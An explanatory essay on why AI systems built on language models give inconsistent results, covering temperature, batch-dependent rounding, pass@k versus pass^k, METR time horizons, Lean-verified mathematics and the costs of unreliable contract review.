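# Reliability and repeatability as conditions for trusting AI systems

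## What reliability means and how it differs from capability

An AI system's reliability is how consistently it does what its users require across repeated attempts, ordinary variations of the request, and time. Its capability is what it can do on at least some attempts. The difference matters for systems built on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they can return different results for the same request.

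Suppose a company's legal department uses such a system to review supplier contracts. On Monday the system drafts a clear, well-organised review of a forty-page services agreement. It identifies the most important clause, on page 31, which renews the agreement for three years unless the company gives notice ninety days before expiry. On Tuesday a colleague submits the same document with the same instruction. The new review reads just as well but does not mention renewal.

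The department now knows that the system can find the clause but does not always do so. It knows very little about what the system will do on Wednesday. Even if the same unchanged process produced both reviews, one success in two attempts is compatible with a success rate anywhere between about 1% and 99%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The process may also have changed overnight, in which case Monday's result is evidence about a system that no longer exists. Nothing in Tuesday's review shows that the clause is missing, so even a more careful reading would have given the colleague no reason to suspect an omission without Monday's review for comparison.

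### How a language model produces text

A language model is a large mathematical function, fitted to a vast amount of text, that takes a passage and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. To write a review, software draws one of these at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage, and repeats the process with the longer passage thousands of times. The software doesn't look up a finished answer, and each draw changes the probabilities for all the later ones. For example, a sentence that starts "The agreement renews" leads directly to the notice period, which the review may never mention if the sentence starts "The agreement expires" instead.

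Temperature controls how often the software draws a word other than the most likely one. If, after "The agreement", the model gives "renews" a probability of 60%, "expires" 30% and "terminates" 10%, then at temperature 1 the software draws with those probabilities. At any other temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. At 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%; at 2, they even out to roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely word approaches 100%, and a setting of zero conventionally means "always choose the most likely word".

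Even with the temperature set to zero, Monday's review may not come back every time. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) condensed 500 US federal appeals decisions, each with one dissenting judge, into five-paragraph disputes between two parties. They gave each dispute to three leading models of 2024 twenty times, with identical wording and a temperature of zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners on different attempts for 10.6% of the disputes, GPT-4o for 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis; the same model had weighed the arguments differently. Because judges had split on these questions and the models are now old, the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current product would overlook a renewal clause, but they do show that a temperature of zero doesn't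 guarantee the same answer each time.

A temperature of zero is also not always the most accurate setting. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 40% of the tested combinations of model, document length and hardware had their best overall accuracy at a higher temperature, though the gains were small compared with those from choosing a better model. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that users often cannot set the temperature of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

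The legal department's "system" consists of a model, a scaffold and a hosted service. The scaffold (some writers say "harness") is the software that turns the model into a product. It includes standing instructions, memory, tools, settings and, in a contract reviewer, often a step that splits long documents and selects the passages to pass to the model. The hosted service is the provider's computers and routing software, which run the model for many customers at once and determine which version of it answers a given request. Tuesday's omission could have come from an unlucky series of draws, from a scaffold that left out page 31 so that the model never received the clause, or from a provider that switched models overnight. The department cannot tell which from the review alone. Because the scaffold and the service also affect the results, a score for the model does not establish how the product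 will behave. Rabanser and colleagues used a single scaffold for each of their two sets of test tasks, and they warn that other scaffolds could yield a qualitatively different picture of reliability.

### Capability, reliability and the terms between them

| Term | Meaning | In the contract case |
|---|---|---|
| Run | One complete attempt by a system at one task | Monday's review is one run, Tuesday's another |
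| Capability | What a system can do on at least some runs | The system found the renewal clause on Monday |
| Reliability | Doing what is required across repeated runs, ordinary variations of the request, and time | The system finds the clause whoever asks, however they word it, this month and next |
| Repeatability | Getting the same result when an identical request goes to an unchanged system | Same file, same instruction, same version: the review flags the same clauses |
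| Robustness | Keeping the same level of success when the request or surroundings change in ways that should not matter | "Review this contract" works as well as "Check this agreement for risks", and a PDF as well as a Word file |
| Stability over time | Behaving the same way from one date or version to the next | The October review flags what the July review flagged, although the vendor has updated the product |

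One good run is enough to establish capability, so researchers often measure it by the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds (pass@k), and measure reliability by the chance that all k succeed (pass^k). The more familiar average success rate can conceal the difference. Rabanser and colleagues compare two systems that both average 60%. One always succeeds on the same 60% of its tasks, while the other succeeds 60% of the time on every task. In the legal department, the first might find renewal clauses in every typed contract and miss them in every scanned one. The department would soon notice and send the scans to a lawyer. It could not work around the second system's failures this way, because any contract might be one of them.

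Reliability also does not require great capability. A plain text search for "renew" can do far less than a language model, but it finds the word in every typed file that contains it, on every run. It also fails predictably, because it always misses a renewal clause worded only as "shall continue for successive three-year terms".

Repeatability is the narrowest of these properties and the easiest to test, but users seldom encounter it in isolation because two lawyers seldom type the same instruction. A repeatable product can still be fragile. It could return the same review to the same words for a year and still miss the clause as soon as someone phrased the request differently.

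### Older meanings of the word

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework, uses a similar definition from an international standard. Reliability targets can be very strict. In aviation certification, for example, the target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

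Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the definition transfers directly to AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, and the same difficulties apply to the contract reviewer. It is unclear what counts as a failure, for example when a review flags the renewal clause but gives the wrong notice period. The conditions are also open-ended, since users will upload leases, faxes and agreements in Portuguese, and a failure rate can't be calculated without a known mix of documents. A vendor's claim that its product is "99% reliable" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the task, the mix of cases and the period.

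Metrology, the science of measurement, has more precise terms for consistency. The terminology appendix to NIST Technical Note 1297 (1994) defines repeatability as close agreement between successive measurements of the same quantity with the same procedure, observer, instrument and place, within a short time. Reproducibility is agreement under changed conditions, and a valid statement of it has to specify which conditions changed. Most claims of robustness would be better if they did the same. For example, a vendor's tests of its reviewer on reworded instructions don't show how it handles scanned documents. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* places "intermediate precision" between repeatability and reproducibility. The procedure and laboratory stay the same over a long time, while calibrations, operators and equipment may change. Intermediate precision is the nearest laboratory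 counterpart to stability over time.

In educational and psychological testing, "reliability" has a narrower meaning. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) describes it as the extent to which scores are consistent across occasions, editions of a test, or raters, and *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) similarly describes it as consistency over replications of a measurement procedure. Testers use a separate term, validity, for whether the scores measure the right thing. An arithmetic test written in difficult English can rank pupils in the same order every time but mostly measure how well they read. *Validity concerns with the Revised Study Process Questionnaire (R-SPQ-2F)* gives the standard view that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity.

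A tester could call a contract reviewer reliable if it always missed the renewal clause, but an engineer could not, because finding the clause is part of performing as required. The engineer's sense is the useful one for someone deciding whether to depend on the product.

### Repeatable and wrong

*Replicability. Politics and Poetics of Accountability, Validation and Legitimation* quotes an example from the methodologists Edward Carmines and Richard Zeller of measurements that are consistent but wrong. A yardstick that is really 40 inches long understates every height by the same proportion, so repeated measurements agree perfectly. NIST defines random error as the difference between one result and the average of endlessly many results under the same conditions, and systematic error as the difference between that average and the true value. Repeating a measurement therefore reveals random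 error but not systematic error.

Suppose the department, alarmed by what happened on Tuesday, starts having the AI review every contract three times. If the reviews disagree, the department knows that something needs checking. If all three report no renewal clause, their agreement could be falsely reassuring, because a scaffold that drops page 31 on every run would produce the same result.

In the legal experiment, Claude 3.5 was by far the most repeatable of the three models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested, giving conflicting answers on about a quarter as many disputes as GPT-4o. Yet it was no more accurate than GPT-4o, siding with the actual court in 52.9% of its answers, against 53.9%. This comparison is limited evidence, since the "right" answer in a split decision is itself open to argument. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) provides clearer evidence, finding that language models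 hallucinated about law, confidently stating things with no basis in fact, even at temperature zero.

A standard of repeatability can also be too strict. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, holds that identical questions should yield identical answers, but allows that several answers may be viable when a question admits several legal approaches. Two good lawyers would not write the same review of the services agreement, so it is not a fault if a system varies its wording or order of topics. But its answer to whether the agreement renews automatically should not vary. Anyone testing repeatability has to decide beforehand which differences count.

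### Trust and warranted trust

People can trust a system for reasons that have little to do with how well it works. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) separates trust, which is an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, which is the system's ability to keep a stated commitment. On this account, a statement of trust is incomplete until it names the commitment, as when a lawyer trusts an AI contract reviewer "to flag every renewal clause". Trust also requires risk, so a lawyer who still reads the whole contract has not trusted the reviewer.

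In their terms, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring how much people trust the system, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. If trust doesn't change, it was based on something else; their example is a polished interface. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the two often go together, but trust based on the interface would remain however bad the model became. Fluent prose could easily have the same effect in the legal department, where Tuesday's review was as well written as Monday's. Oddly, this definition means someone can have unwarranted trust in a sound system. That causes them no problems until the system changes and their trust stays the same.

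For practical purposes, trust in a system is warranted when people's willingness to rely on it matches how reliable it is. Jacovi and colleagues associate too much trust with misuse and too little with disuse, so a department that abandons a reliable tool after one bad day has also made a mistake.

This leads to the testable claim that even excellent best results do not justify relying on a system unsupervised if it is unreliable. Someone who acts on a system's output without checking it gets the result of whichever run happens to occur, and the best run on record does not show how bad that result could be. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the basis for its other characteristics, such as safety and fairness. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a 90% success rate may be good enough for an assistant but not for a system working alone, if nobody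 can predict which tasks it will fail.

Reliability matters most when a system works unsupervised. Where there is a verifier, meaning a person, test or program that can tell a correct result from a wrong one, users can keep the good runs and discard the bad. In brainstorming, they may want each run to differ. One objection is that reliability will improve on its own as capability grows, because a system that is never wrong is never inconsistent either. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this logic in *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to their study, but dispute the timing. They think autonomous, high-stakes work would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. Those thresholds are their judgement rather than a measurement, and a department for which a missed renewal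 costs a few hundred pounds might reasonably accept lower accuracy.

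## Why excellent best results are not enough, and when they are

A demonstration of an AI system may be one good run that the vendor picked from several. How much the other runs matter depends mainly on how serious a failure would be and whether anyone could easily spot it.

### Two scores from the same runs

The same system can score high on pass@k (at least one success in k runs) and low on pass^k (success in all k). Suppose agents A and B both succeed on 80% of attempts overall. Agent A solves 80% of its tasks every time and never solves the rest. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task on each run, independently of its other runs.

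| | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | 99.9997% | 17% |

B's chance of failing a task eight times in a row is 0.2^8, or about 1 in 390,000, so B succeeds at least once on almost every task. Its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.8^8, or 17%. Extra runs don't change A's results. A vendor who showed customers the best of eight runs would make B look almost perfect, but a customer who needed the same job done correctly eight days in a row would have a much better chance with A.

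Pass@k comes from research on systems that write computer code. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), a study of coding tests, Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019, counting a problem as solved if at least one of k generated programs passed every test. With only k programs per problem, the score depended heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, reduced the noise by generating a larger number of programs, n, counting the correct ones, c, and calculating how often a random selection of k would include a correct one:

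pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The matching estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of selections of k runs in which every run succeeded. For example, ten runs with eight successes contain 45 pairs. Both runs succeeded in 28 of them and both failed in one, so pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%, and pass@2 is 44/45, or 98%.

Evaluators need to calculate pass@k and pass^k by counting, task by task, and then average the results. Taking 80% as the true success rate and multiplying instead gives 64% for pass^k and 96% for pass@k. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, and by the same reasoning it overestimates pass^k, so it tends to make a system look less capable and more reliable than it is. Applying the shortcut to an average over many tasks is worse, because it would give agent A the same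 17% as agent B.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to test customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to exchange an order, and the agent has to follow the company's rules while using tools that change the company's records. The benchmark scores a run by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one, so a polite conversation that ends in the wrong refund counts as a failure. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 in the retail part was below 25%. Those scores are now out of date, but the test remains in use, and Rabanser and colleagues adopted it to measure consistency.

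Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published the results of repeated runs on its software tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which the runs in 83% of sets either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of sets. On those tasks, at least, agents resemble A more than a simple average would suggest. Some of the agreement may come from the testing itself, since runs launched together can share the same faulty server.

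### How errors add up over many steps

Long tasks create a similar problem within a single run. An agent that amends a contract, updates the company's register and emails the supplier has several chances to go wrong. If all n steps of a task must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds only 36% of the time. This rises to 82% at 99% per step, and to 98% at 99.9% per step.

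Few real tasks fit this formula, partly because agents can recover from errors. An agent whose database search returns nothing can reword the query. If it makes a mistake on 5% of steps but repairs four out of five of these mistakes, only 1% of steps fail, and the 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time instead of 36%.

Steps also differ in difficulty. Nineteen steps at 99.9% and one at 60% give an overall success rate of 59%, and perfecting the nineteen easy steps would raise it only to 60%. Failures may share a cause. If the agent fails at every step on the same 5% of documents, perhaps bad scans, and makes no mistakes on the rest, the overall success rate is 95%.

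When every step is necessary, a task's success rate cannot be higher than that of its least reliable step, counting repaired errors as successes, and its failure rate cannot be higher than the sum of the steps' failure rates. These limits hold however the failures are related, but they are wide. For twenty steps that each succeed 95% of the time, they allow any overall success rate from 0% to 95%. Scores for individual steps are therefore a poor substitute for running whole tasks, and the more places there are for an error to go unrepaired, the more reliable each step has to be.

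### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how an agent's success rate declines as tasks get longer. It covers more than a hundred software tasks and defines the length of each as the time a human expert needs for it. METR fits a curve to the agent's results and finds the task length at which the curve predicts a given success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed on about half of its attempts at tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the agent itself takes. The 80% horizon, the length at which predicted success is 80%, is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

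In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that success rates decline on longer tasks because an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord reasoned that longer tasks contain more steps, any of which could end the attempt, so the model is a continuous version of p^n.

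If an agent has a half-life of h, its chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). That chance is 80% when t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. It is 99% when t = 0.0145h, which is a task that takes an expert 52 seconds if the agent's half-life is one hour.

METR's measurements for two of Anthropic's Claude models show a larger drop than the half-life model predicts:

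| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted from a constant failure rate | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original task suite) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

The tasks Opus 4.5 can complete with 80% success are almost 11 times shorter than those it can complete with 50% success. For Mythos Preview the factor is at least 5, but the gap may not have narrowed. METR has too few long tasks to measure beyond 16 hours, so that figure for 50% success is only a lower bound, and a true value of about 33 hours would make the gap as wide as Opus 4.5's. METR also changed its task suite between the two measurements, although the revised estimates for 14 models in METR (2026) generally fell within the earlier margins of error. METR does not appear to have published a comparable pair of figures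 for later models.

The gap means agents fail more short tasks than a single half-life would predict from their success on long ones. Ord has since concluded that their failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao objects that METR's curve cannot support this conclusion, because differences between tasks would produce the same shape. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours. Each task has a constant failure rate, yet the combined 80% horizon is 21 minutes and the 50% horizon is just under two hours, a ratio of 0.18 instead of the 0.32 that a single half-life would give.

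Repeated runs of the same tasks can help separate these explanations, because differences between tasks make an agent's runs on the same task agree more often. When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model clearly showed a failure rate that falls during the work. The test depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, including that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. The question matters to users because they can learn to avoid hard tasks if the tasks differ in recognisable ways, but choosing tasks would not help if every task had a high failure rate at the start.

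Neither horizon measures consistency directly, since an 80% success rate at a given length could come from an agent like A or one like B. Zhao cites work by Merlet Echavarría that required four successes in a row, which shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4. The horizons are also specific to software tasks, so the figure of 3 hours 6 minutes doesn't show how long a contract review a company can safely delegate.

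### How reliable is reliable enough?

Whether excellent best results are enough depends on how much is lost when the system is wrong. Suppose a correct result brings a gain V, a wrong one brings a loss L, and not using the system brings neither. If the system succeeds with probability p and nobody checks its work, the average gain is pV − (1 − p)L. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(V + L).

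If a correct contract review saves £100 of a lawyer's time and a wrong one costs the company £900, the system breaks even when 90% of its reviews are correct. The break-even point would be 50% if a wrong review cost £100, and 99% if it cost £9,900. The same system, with the same accuracy, can therefore be good enough for one department and unacceptable for another.

Agents A and B both fall short of 90%, and using either on every contract would lose the company an average of £100 per review. But if A's failures follow a recognisable pattern, the company can use A only for the contracts it handles correctly, gaining £100 each time, which it can't do with B.

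However, the threshold applies to p, not to pass^k. B's 17% chance of eight successes in a row is no additional reason to reject it for eight unrelated contracts, because their gains and losses add up. That 17% chance would be a decisive reason to reject B if the eight documents belonged to one merger and a single error could make the deal fail.

The formula also assumes that the company knows p and can afford an occasional loss. A few good runs cannot show that p is above 90%, and a small firm should require a higher p than the formula gives if one missed clause could bankrupt it.

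Checking can lower the success rate at which a system is worth using. Suppose a lawyer can check each review for £20 and always catches mistakes, so a wrong review costs the company only the price of the check. The average gain is then pV − C, where C is the cost of checking, and the threshold falls from 90% to 20%. At a success rate of 80%, an average loss of £100 becomes a gain of £60. Checking is worthwhile whenever it costs less than the losses it prevents, which here average £180 per review. But if the lawyer has to reread the whole contract to check the review, C approaches £100 and the system saves almost nothing.

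### When one success is enough

If runs are also cheap, the user can keep trying until a result passes the check. When each run succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, so a system that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is worth using if a hundred runs and checks cost less than a correct result is worth. Pass@k is then the right score, and requiring a high pass^k would rule out a useful system. Researchers who test code automatically therefore had good reason to start with pass@k.

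The argument requires a sound verifier, one that never accepts a wrong result, and it is weakest when successes are rare. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct result but also accepts 2% of wrong ones. If the system is right 80% of the time, 99.5% of the accepted results are correct. If it is right 1% of the time, 10,000 attempts produce 100 correct results and 198 wrong ones that pass, so only about a third of the accepted results are correct, far below the 90% threshold in the contract example.

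People without a verifier sometimes run a system several times and take the majority answer. On a yes-or-no question, a majority vote over five independent runs would raise B's accuracy from 80% to 94%, enough to clear the threshold. It would not raise A's accuracy, because A would return the same wrong answer in all five runs on the questions it cannot solve.

### Mathematics with and without a verifier

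Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, gives mathematics something close to a sound verifier that takes little computation to run. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a test in which AI systems had to prove or disprove mathematical statements in Lean. Epoch AI asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to choose 68 important unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős, who posed many hundreds of them. Five models had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

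A success rate of 3% would be hopeless for unchecked work. Here, though, the failed attempts misled nobody, because they ran out of budget without producing a proof that passed. Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
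|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Agent A seems to solve problems 74 and 126 dependably, but it solved the other three only on some attempts. Repeated attempts don't fully explain those three extra solutions, because each cost more than the original test's $300 limit. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems solved none of them. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Some institutions might consider that a bargain, since Bloom chose problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal. But the successful runs alone give a very misleading idea of the cost.

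A proof checked in Lean is only as useful as the statement it proves. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, explains that the checking software compares each submission with a trusted version of the problem and rejects proofs of anything else. Bloom reviewed the statements that Epoch AI had translated into Lean by machine. People still have to trust the checking software, but not the model. Writing proofs in Lean can be a huge job. For one earlier result on an Erdős problem, an 18-page proof grew to 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the paper could cite.

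OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 mixed checked and unchecked work. The company published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from a model it had not released. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that had no Lean check.

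OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error in one also invalidated a construction that two others used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised another 14, correcting proofs, claims and assumptions, Infobae reported in *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his specialty and found seven that seemed relevant to him, only one of which had a Lean proof. Mathematicians still had to check the unchecked manuscripts, which is slower than generating them.

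The release is also weak evidence about the model's success rate. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, but published only the results it considered significant enough. Dividing 372 by 4,000 would therefore not give a success rate. Sutherland wanted the company to publish the failures too. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he also advised treating claims that the model solved problems in one attempt as unverified until others could repeat the work. A valid proof is valid however many attempts came before it, so it cannot show that the model usually succeeds on the first attempt.

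The checked results still strongly support the case for valuing rare successes. By 29 October, Epoch AI had listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved, many of them through OpenAI's release. Mathematicians can use a correct proof without knowing how often the model fails.

They do need to know what Lean has checked. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the two did not match. The Lean version often placed stricter conditions on the functions involved, so Lean's check did not guarantee that the paper's argument was right. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says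 its models may have found two different proofs.

### Work that lacks a good verifier

Most professional work has no automatic checker like Lean. Even in mathematics, experts have to read proofs written in ordinary language. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to establish whether its attempts at ten research problems were correct without expert review. Outside mathematics, there may not even be a clear line between right and wrong. Sheryl Hsu, an OpenAI researcher, told Scientific American that answers to the questions people want help with may be mostly correct with some errors, or correct but badly presented. Strategy papers, literature reviews and legal opinions all have this problem, and two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a draft is good enough.

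People may not learn whether a prediction or piece of advice was right until it is too late to choose a different one. A company will eventually find out whether a sales forecast was right, and a patient may find out whether a treatment worked, but neither can use that knowledge to choose among several answers today. Irreversible actions pose a similar problem. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the error is easy to recognise, but recognising it doesn't bring the money back. For such tasks, the check has to come before the agent acts, or the agent has to be reliable enough to work without one.

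Results are easier to check in software because programmers can run tests, but a test covers only the cases its author thought of. A program can pass every test and still fail on a customer's unusual data. How much a user can rely on pass@k therefore depends on the quality of the tests.

A single piece of work can also be easy to check in one respect and hard in another. If an AI contract review lists a renewal clause on page 31, a lawyer can check that page in a minute. If it lists no renewal clause, the lawyer has to read all forty pages to confirm that. The department could safely use an unreliable system to look for clauses its lawyers might otherwise miss, because they can quickly verify each one it finds, but not to decide which contracts they can skip reading.

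## Why the same request can get different results

The simplest reason two AI reviews of the same contract differ is that the software draws each word at random. Small chances of drawing a less likely word add up over a long text. Even if the most likely word had a 99% probability at every step, a 1,000-word answer would consist entirely of most likely words only about once in 23,000 runs.

Most of the resulting differences are harmless, such as "ends" instead of "expires". The ones that matter occur where the rest of the answer depends on the word chosen. Suppose a model is reviewing a contract and has to write "yes" or "no" after "Renews automatically:". The correct answer is "yes", and the model gives it a probability of 70%. It will write "no" on 30% of runs, and the rest of the review will probably fit whichever word it wrote. A temperature of zero would produce "yes" every time. But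 if "no" had the 70% probability, the same setting would make the review wrong every time.

Random draws can be repeated. Computers usually calculate "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, so software that reuses the seed makes the same draws. The same draws lead to the same text only if the model's probabilities are also the same, and on a shared service those probabilities often differ very slightly.

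### Rounding and other people's requests

Computers keep only a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the engineer Horace He gives an extreme example with three numbers:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros, runs out of digits and loses the 0.1. In the second, the large numbers cancel out first, so the 0.1 survives. The same thing can happen with smaller numbers. A computer that kept only three digits would work out 1,230 + 4 + 4 from left to right as 1,230, because it would round 1,234 down each time. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,240. When He added eight numbers in different orders, the computer produced 102 different totals, although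 the numbers should add up to zero.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers to calculate the probability of each next word. According to Thinking Machines, the software usually fixes the order of addition, so repeating the same calculation on the same chip gives exactly the same result. For language models in normal use, the company therefore rejects the common explanation that answers vary because a chip's cores finish their work in an unpredictable order and the software adds up their results in that order.

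The order changes when the number of requests changes. Providers process several users' requests together, in a batch, to make full use of their chips. In a large batch, each core has enough work to add up a whole list by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each list between several cores and then combines their subtotals, which changes the rounding. A user who sends the same request at noon and at midnight may therefore get slightly different probabilities because the service is busier at noon. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by LMSYS, which develops a program for running language models, gives the same explanation. The size of the batch can affect the answer, but other users' text does not leak into it.

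These tiny differences matter at temperature zero when two words are almost tied as the most likely next word. A change in a late decimal place can put the other word ahead, and the rest of the response then builds on that word.

Thinking Machines tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. The most common one appeared only 78 times, so the chance that two answers picked at random matched word for word was below 8%. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or word fragments). At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. The test shows how easily the wording changes, but a single prompt can't establish how often the facts do.

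Thinking Machines then rewrote the operations that add up numbers so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. For example, the usual software might divide a list of 1,000 entries into four parts of 250 to use four cores. The new version always divides it into three parts of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With this fix, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers, the first version of the fix took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. That slowdown would be expensive for a busy service. However, Thinking Machines had not put much effort into speed, and LMSYS has since used the same work to build a deterministic mode.

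Batch effects are a plausible cause of the reversals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found when they repeatedly gave commercial models the same legal disputes at temperature zero. Only the providers could confirm this, because customers can't see the size of the batch their request was in.

### How agents turn small differences into large ones

Agents magnify small differences because their actions determine what they read next. A simple contract reviewer reads the same forty pages on every run, but an agent that searches a company's files reads whatever its search returns. If one run searches for "renewal" and another for "termination", the first may retrieve the renewal clause and the second a page about breach of contract. The two runs then have different evidence, so they could produce contradictory reviews even if the model handled every page in the same way.

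The chance that an agent takes a different path grows with every step, just as the chance of an error does. Different paths can still lead to the same result, since there is usually more than one way to fix a bug. The serious differences come from steps the agent cannot undo, such as deleting a file or emailing a supplier.

An agent's environment also varies between runs. A web search on Tuesday may return a page that did not exist on Monday, or a slow server may fail to respond during one run. A deterministic model would therefore not make an agent repeatable unless its tools also returned the same results.

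### Errors that recur and errors that don't

When a system fails, it is useful to know whether it would fail again in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. They correspond roughly to systematic and random error in metrology. The researchers use "error-incoherence" for the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the system makes the same errors every time and 1 if all the error comes from variance.

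The measure is easiest to follow for a software test scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If an agent's programs pass the test with probability p, their average score is p. The squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Together they equal the failure rate, 1 − p, and variance makes up a fraction p of that total. Over a set of tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a new run would pass a test that a previous run failed.

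Agents A and B both succeed on 80% of attempts but have very different error-incoherence scores. A always fails the same tasks, so its score is 0. B has an 80% chance of succeeding when it retries a task it failed, so its score is 0.8.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models available in summer 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and real software problems for agents to fix. Each model generally made at least 30 attempts at each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers also changed the worked examples in the prompt between attempts, so those results reflect both random sampling and small changes in the request.

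Across all the tasks and models, errors were less consistent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers controlled for difficulty by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. The researchers found the same pattern when agents took more actions than usual to fix a software problem.

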